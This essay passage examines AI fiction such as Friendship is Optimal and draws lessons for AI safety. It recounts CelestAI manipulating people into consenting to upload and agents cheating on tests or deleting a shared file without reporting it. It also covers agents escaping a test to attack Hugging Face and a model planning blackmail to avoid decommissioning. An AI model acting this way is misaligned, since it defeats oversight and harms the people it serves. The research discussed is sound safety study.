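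The novel allows this reading. Lawrence's second rule forbids Prime Intellect to read minds to predict behaviour, but Caroline had just told it aloud that humans need something to struggle against. On this reading, Prime Intellect treated her argument as a request and supplied a struggle. She would not have defeated it, and her one important decision in six centuries would have changed nothing outside the simulation.

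### What would be left for people to do

Yudkowsky took up the same worry in 2008 in "Amputation of Destiny", a blog essay about Banks's Culture. He admired the books, especially *The Player of Games*, but he didn't want to live in the Culture. Life there holds little challenge and few surprises. Its citizens play very complicated games with no lasting consequences. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which helps them even when it could have told them to work it out for themselves. They seem no cleverer at four hundred than they were when young, and then they choose to die. Yudkowsky suspects that their lack of growth and their choice to die are connected.

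Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, but Aslan musters the army and defeats the Witch, and the children are "just along for the ride". The Minds likewise replace the humans as main characters. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same long life, wealth and freedom with no Minds nearby. Banks's reply that people in the Culture can always refuse or leave doesn't address this complaint, because a citizen who stays and is never forced into anything still has nothing important to do.

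Banks had written that good works among poorer civilisations were the only justification for the Culture's easy life. Yudkowsky thought this was a weak foundation, because the Minds could do that work faster without human help and eventually nobody would need rescuing.

He saw two solutions. Either superintelligences stay out of people's lives, or the people have different emotions, so that being outclassed doesn't trouble them. He reserved the second for minds not yet created. For people already alive, he wanted a superintelligence with no inner life that would put better background rules in place and then withdraw. People would grow towards the level of Minds at whatever pace was good for them, and decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to make.

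One reader objected that among six billion people somebody would want to become a Mind at once, and everybody else would again be living alongside a superior being. Yudkowsky suggested that time might run at different speeds for different people, so that nobody would have to race to keep up. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was only reporting his intuitions, and asked for arguments that engaged with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to argue about basic values except by describing the alternatives and seeing which one people want. Another reader felt no need to be needed and wanted to live in the Culture.

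That last answer is hard to dismiss. If people differ this much, a machine would have to give each of them a different life.

### Friendship is Optimal

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about a runaway superintelligence. Iceman published it in instalments on a *My Little Pony* fan fiction site. In posts on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, Iceman described it as a story about an optimizer and thanked the members who had helped edit it.

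Hanna runs a games company, Hofvarpnir Studios, and is one of the world's leading AI researchers. According to the fan-written TV Tropes page on *Friendship is Optimal*, she built an AI to play Loki in an earlier game, and the company switched it off when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. She fears that somebody else will build a worse one and leave it on. When the toymaker Hasbro commissions an online game based on its pony cartoon, she creates CelestAI to play the ruling pony, Princess Celestia. CelestAI's one goal is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies".

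CelestAI starts with the game, Equestria Online, which comes out in 2011. She thinks far faster than her players and learns how to influence each of them. She can steer them with points, badges and high-score tables, which have no use inside the game, because people like to see numbers go up.

Next she invents uploading, which moves a person's mind into the game and destroys the body. She negotiates a deal with Hasbro to offer it to the public. Hanna's colleague Lars dislikes the deal but accepts it for the money and the chance to take credit. Many of the first people to upload are already dying.

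Meanwhile, she deals with competitors. She breaks into every website she can find that hosts Hanna's research and deletes the copies, and she persuades programmers who understand the research to upload. She also destroys rival AIs. A depressed programmer had accidentally built one that was about to release a plague that would freeze every human face into something like a smile.

After that, as people with necessary but unpleasant jobs emigrate, life gets harder for those who remain, and more of them decide to go. Lars finds that the fortune he has made from the game buys less and less. Within a few decades one man is left on Earth. He refuses to the end, and CelestAI waits for him to die. Then she turns the planet into computing equipment, followed by the solar system, the galaxy and other galaxies. She accepts that this will be slow, because her probes cannot travel faster than light.

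Prime Intellect enlarges itself in fifteen minutes, before anyone outside the laboratory knows it can. CelestAI takes years to become unstoppable, and much of her rise happens in public, as a business with customers. It also depends less on a loophole in physics than Prime Intellect's does. TV Tropes calls her microscopic robots unrealistic, but attributes most of her power to speed and a knowledge of psychology.

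### How CelestAI wins consent

Hanna's rules forbid CelestAI to coerce people, or to upload them or alter their minds unless they agree in speech or writing. CelestAI never breaks these rules, but she has to obey only their wording, which doesn't require people to be sober or to understand what they are agreeing to.

CelestAI talks to David, a lonely student, about his failures with women and offers him a world where things will be different. The story leaves open whether what she tells him about dating is true. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to one of the centres where people upload. Lars is harder to persuade because he finds the ponies girlish and resents being handled. CelestAI gets him to a centre and serves him a virtual beer. He is drunk after one glass, probably because she has put much more alcohol into his blood than a beer would, and he agrees to upload. When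 he protests that arranging events until someone says yes is coercion, she replies that it doesn't meet the definition in her programming.

Lars then spends a miserable month as a pony called Hoppy Times before he asks her to change his brain so that he will enjoy it. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would reach this decision by himself. She stares at him until he realises that she had arranged the terrible month for that purpose.

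In each case CelestAI can choose among many sequences of events and estimate how likely the person is to agree after each one. Her rule forbids uploading without a yes but places almost no limit on the events that come before it, so she can search for the sequence that makes a yes most likely. Asking permission restrains an ordinary company because the company can't predict the answer very well and has few ways to change it. The better a machine is at predicting and changing the answer, the less anyone can learn from a yes about what the person wanted beforehand.

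Lawrence had tried to give Prime Intellect three restrictions, and only the one against changing people without permission resembles Hanna's. His ban on interpreting minds to predict behaviour would have made *P*(yes | *e*) much harder to estimate, and his ban on manipulating people's surroundings, which Prime Intellect rejected, would have limited the choice of *e*. As designed, his restrictions protected consent much better than Hanna's rule. But Prime Intellect could weigh them against the harm of letting people die, and it carried out the Change without asking anybody. Hanna's rule is absolute, so it protects even the last man on Earth from being uploaded, though he is alone by then.

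### Who counts as human

CelestAI satisfies the values of humans, as defined in Hanna's program, and treats everything else as raw material. After the last man dies, she uses Earth's animals and plants this way, and she does the same to inhabited planets elsewhere. One alien species fits the definition, although most people wouldn't call its members human, and CelestAI absorbs it into Equestria. She isn't hostile to the other aliens and only wants their atoms, whereas Prime Intellect saw the aliens it found as a threat.

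Inside Equestria, CelestAI also makes new minds. Each uploaded person lives in a "shard", a world whose other inhabitants she designs to suit that person. David's has about twenty mares to every stallion, and Lars's has nearly a hundred. Butterscotch, a pony David befriended while he was still a player, gets a full mind when he uploads, and CelestAI edits parts of her past, including a history of constant bullying. Butterscotch may be perfectly happy, but CelestAI made her to be happy with David, a problem that neither the novel nor the Culture books quite raise.

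### Paradise or horror

*MLP*, a gwern.net essay on the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers divided about evenly between calling the result a utopia and calling it a horrifying dystopia. TV Tropes treats it as horror and remarks that some people needed telling that the story wasn't meant as wish-fulfilment. It dwells on those who stayed behind while civilisation fell apart around them, and on what happened to the inhabitants of other planets. Steven Bukal, who sent Iceman comments on the story, thought one of its strengths was showing repeatedly that anyone who talks to a superintelligence comes away in the state of mind it wanted. That makes the happiest characters' testimony less reliable, since a contented pony would praise Equestria whether or not the person it used to be had been right to go.

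People who like the outcome point out that the ponies are never ill and don't have to die. CelestAI will let a person die on request if she is convinced that death would satisfy that person's values. She gives people challenges as well as pleasure. David has to learn magic from the beginning, almost certainly because he values learning things that way, so he gets the kind of challenge that Yudkowsky found missing in the Culture. One admirer called the story's future far better than almost anything remotely plausible, while granting that it was a dystopia for every species but one. Another compared creating Butterscotch to having a child, without the risk of a bad upbringing.

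The two camps disagree partly because they compare Equestria with different things. Compared with the future people might have chosen for themselves, it is a disaster that began with a few careless definitions. But some of the other AIs in the story are worse, such as the one that was about to release the face-freezing plague. A post headed *Friendship is Optimal*, on the forum for the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting, makes both comparisons. It says that humanity got absurdly lucky, given how many people were tinkering with such machines, but it also calls for tighter rules on consent and some ethical limits on which values the machine will satisfy.

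The story hints that Hanna made the second comparison herself and released CelestAI knowing most of what would follow. She uploads too, and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister. Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, but later had a change of mind about the theory behind it.

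## Whether the stories taught the right lessons about AI

Iceman came to think that *Friendship is Optimal* had taught readers to expect the wrong kind of machine. This matters for AI research only if such stories influenced researchers, and a resemblance between a plot and a theory doesn't prove that they did. I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, before most of this fiction existed.

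### Which stories reached researchers

The clearest case is Vinge's influence on Yudkowsky, who has described it. As a teenager he read *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories with comments by the author. In one comment, Vinge recalls that straightforward extrapolation of technology led him over an abyss, because he could not write about a mind greater than his own. Yudkowsky says he knew then what he would do with the rest of his life. Vinge's argument about prediction, made in his own voice, impressed him more than any of the plots.

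*Friendship is Optimal* reached a whole community, and some LessWrong members later suggested it as an introduction to AI risk. In one discussion of what to give newcomers, a supporter said the ponies helped because they made the paradise somebody else's wish fulfilment. Another member thought people who didn't like the cartoon would miss most of what made the story inspiring. The story's fame is limited, though, and one academic who mentions it at AI conferences reports getting puzzled looks.

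There is little evidence that Williams's novel influenced AI research. The reviews on Slashdot and in *IEEE Security & Privacy* show that technically minded people read it, but not that any of them changed their research because of it. The best-documented influence is Yudkowsky's on Williams, who used Yudkowsky's theory to criticise the machine in his own novel.

### The case against learning from fiction

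In an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. In the essay, he complains that people respond to the subject of advanced AI more than half the time by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't believe those stories are true, but he thinks the stories distort their judgement anyway.

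A storyteller has to choose a single course of events, whereas a forecaster should spread probability over many. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Yudkowsky worries that people who start from a film end up discussing how far reality will differ from it, when they had no reason to start there. Worst of all, in his view, they remember a story instead of imagining other possibilities.

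Williams's notes on his novel support this objection. He gave Prime Intellect a loophole in physics and readable registers because he needed them for the plot, so a reader who took either as a forecast would have been misled.

A story can refute a general claim, because a counterexample only has to be possible. In *Friendship is Optimal*, a machine takes over the world even though it always gets permission before it changes anybody. The story shows that requiring such permission isn't enough to make a machine safe, but it isn't evidence of how likely such a machine is.

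In November 2023 Iceman made a more specific objection in a post called *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. Iceman argued that trained AI systems have no explicit goal like CelestAI's, and that readers had learned from the stories to expect one. Hanna writes CelestAI's goal into its program, and the rest of the plot follows from her wording. The developers of a language model instead adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjust them again to favour the answers they prefer. They can't find a goal by inspecting the finished model, and it may not have a single goal.

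If so, careless wording is less dangerous than the story suggests. A developer who asks a language model to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies" relies on everything the model has learned about what people mean by such requests. CelestAI also understood what people meant, but her program gave her no reason to act on it.

People who still expect goal-directed AI reply that a system can have a goal that nobody wrote down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example, in which researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Training gave the agent something like a goal, but it was the wrong one, because the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

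Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made the strongest version of this reply in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, published in the same month as Iceman's post. A long task involves obstacles that nobody foresaw. To finish such a task, a system has to notice each obstacle and change its approach while still pursuing the same result. A system that does this reliably behaves as if it wants the result, whatever is going on inside it. Soares therefore thought that the AI systems of 2023 seemed to want nothing for the same reason that they were bad at long tasks. Since customers will pay for systems that can do long tasks, developers will build systems that behave as if they want things.

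This answers the claim that a machine needs an explicit goal to be dangerous. It does not show that a machine would be like CelestAI, whose single goal covers every situation and never ends. A system might pursue one result for a day, finish, and pursue a different one the next day. Iceman and Soares could both be right if training produces machines that persist at each task but pursue no goal beyond it.

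### Agents that cheat

Language models now work as agents, using tools and making decisions over many steps, often with nobody checking each one. Part of Iceman's case is therefore out of date. Models with no goal written into them pursue results through long tasks, much as Soares expected, and sometimes cheat to get them.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that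 another team was using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, but the margins of error are wide. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

Such figures support one lesson of the stories, that an AI can satisfy the wording of an instruction without serving its purpose. The agent that cleared the shared store did what the request literally asked for, just as CelestAI gets the consent her rule requires by serving Lars a virtual beer. Builders of ordinary software agents now face the problem Iceman wrote about.

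The test results don't show that the agents have a lasting goal or want power, since an agent can take a shortcut on one task and carry nothing over to the next. They also don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday use, because the test's designers chose situations that give an agent a chance to cheat. Cheating rates vary between models, and some of the most capable models cheat least, which is evidence against any story in which building a capable machine inevitably leads to cheating.

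Other counts may instead miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, none of which prompted a model to cheat. Because the monitor can miss cheating, the institute treats its results as lower bounds. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects unverified complaints from users. Of its 3,607 reports, 43.4 per cent involve overeagerness and 6.0 per cent involve reward hacking, the researchers' term for cheating a task's scoring. Only 24 involve an AI modifying itself. If the complaints are representative, the most common problem is more like Williamson's humanoid reaching for Underhill's hat than a seed AI rewriting itself.

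The most dramatic case came in July 2026. As Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their closed system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scoring. Vinge had predicted that people would be unable to confine a superintelligence, and these agents escaped without being superintelligent. But they were trying to raise their test score, a much smaller aim than that of any machine in the novels.

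Agents also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

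None of the stories prepares a reader for agents whose conduct depends so heavily on what their neighbours do. CelestAI would not change her goal because another machine had got away with something. These agents look more like the systems Iceman described, which have habits and sensitivities but no single fixed aim. That does not make them safer, because a bad habit can spread through a large group of agents faster than people can correct it.

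Learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour as well. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals, which nobody had trained it to do. Firm instructions not to cheat made this worse, probably because a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to be the sort of system that ignores bans.

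### Microsoft's draft code and the First Law

Asimov's First Law ranks protecting people above obeying them, and much of what goes wrong in Williams's novel follows from that ranking. In September 2026 Microsoft proposed the reverse ranking for its own models in a draft code of conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

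Under this code, Prime Intellect would have let Lawrence add his third restriction, and it would not have needed to enlarge itself to keep Caroline alive. She would probably have died of the morphine. The code accepts that a machine will sometimes stand by when it could have helped, so that people can still stop it when its idea of help is wrong. Prime Intellect judged that shutting down four hundred inhabited worlds was a reasonable precaution, which suggests that the tradeoff is a good one.

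Human control depends on the judgment of the people who have it, though. Blake and Mitchell wanted a computer that would put orders above lives, and Lawrence could not bring himself to use the circuit breakers. Requiring a machine to accept shutdown does nothing if nobody gives the order, and requiring it to obey makes it more useful to people with bad intentions. Partly for that reason, a code of conduct for AI also needs limits on what anyone may order. Woollacott (2026) notes in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company's draft also bans certain actions.

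Microsoft also can't install its code the way Asimov's engineers install a Law. It has not yet used the draft in training, and when it does, training will make its models more likely to follow the code but won't guarantee it. Cheating on a test violates the code, so measurements like Gray Swan's will give some idea of whether the training has worked.

### Stories as training data

Yudkowsky objected that stories are poor evidence about AI. He was thinking of human readers, but language models learn from text that includes fiction about machines. A story might therefore help to produce the behaviour it describes, even if it is worthless as a forecast.

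In Anthropic's experiments on blackmail, a model plays an AI agent in a fictional organisation and learns from emails that someone plans to shut it down. It also finds material it could use against that person. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the model was instructed to serve American interests. It reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", and planned to threaten an employee named Kyle with exposing his affair. Asimov's Calvin attributes the same reasoning to the Machines.

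One could argue that the stories got this right, since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive, but Kutasov and colleagues prefer another explanation. Earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not covered agents using tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. They think it most likely learned this behavior from science fiction. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character.

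To test the explanation further, they tried to change what the model expected of AIs:

1. They had a language model write stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other situations in the tests.
2. They trained a base model, which has learned only to predict text, on 14 million tokens of these stories. A token is a word or part of a word.
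3. They trained it on ordinary conversations so that it would work as an assistant, and compared it with a model that had skipped the stories.

The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. In a larger experiment, the researchers combined documents about the constitution with about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens. Many were about difficult conversations with users, and they described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. Adding the stories cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. With a large, well-constructed mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

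Stories may work because they can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. In other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Still, the researchers don't know which features of the stories are necessary, and think any collection about kind, ethical AIs might work.

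The experiment doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause. A direct test would vary the text a model is first trained on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models misbehave more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

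Hu, Wright and colleagues got a similar result with existing models in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Their training documents were about whether Claude tends to cheat but contained no examples of cheating. The model then cheated more or less depending on the claims in the documents.

The influential text in both studies was synthetic and discussed AI directly, so neither study shows how much a novel contributes. Warnings about AI from safety researchers could have the same effect as horror stories. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* has been free online for more than twenty years and is probably in some training data, but it would be a tiny part of the total. Prime Intellect is also a mixed example, since it never lies to Lawrence about its reasons and breaks down because it cares whether it has done harm.

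Better stories would not solve the problem of cheating either. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training kept rewarding cheating.
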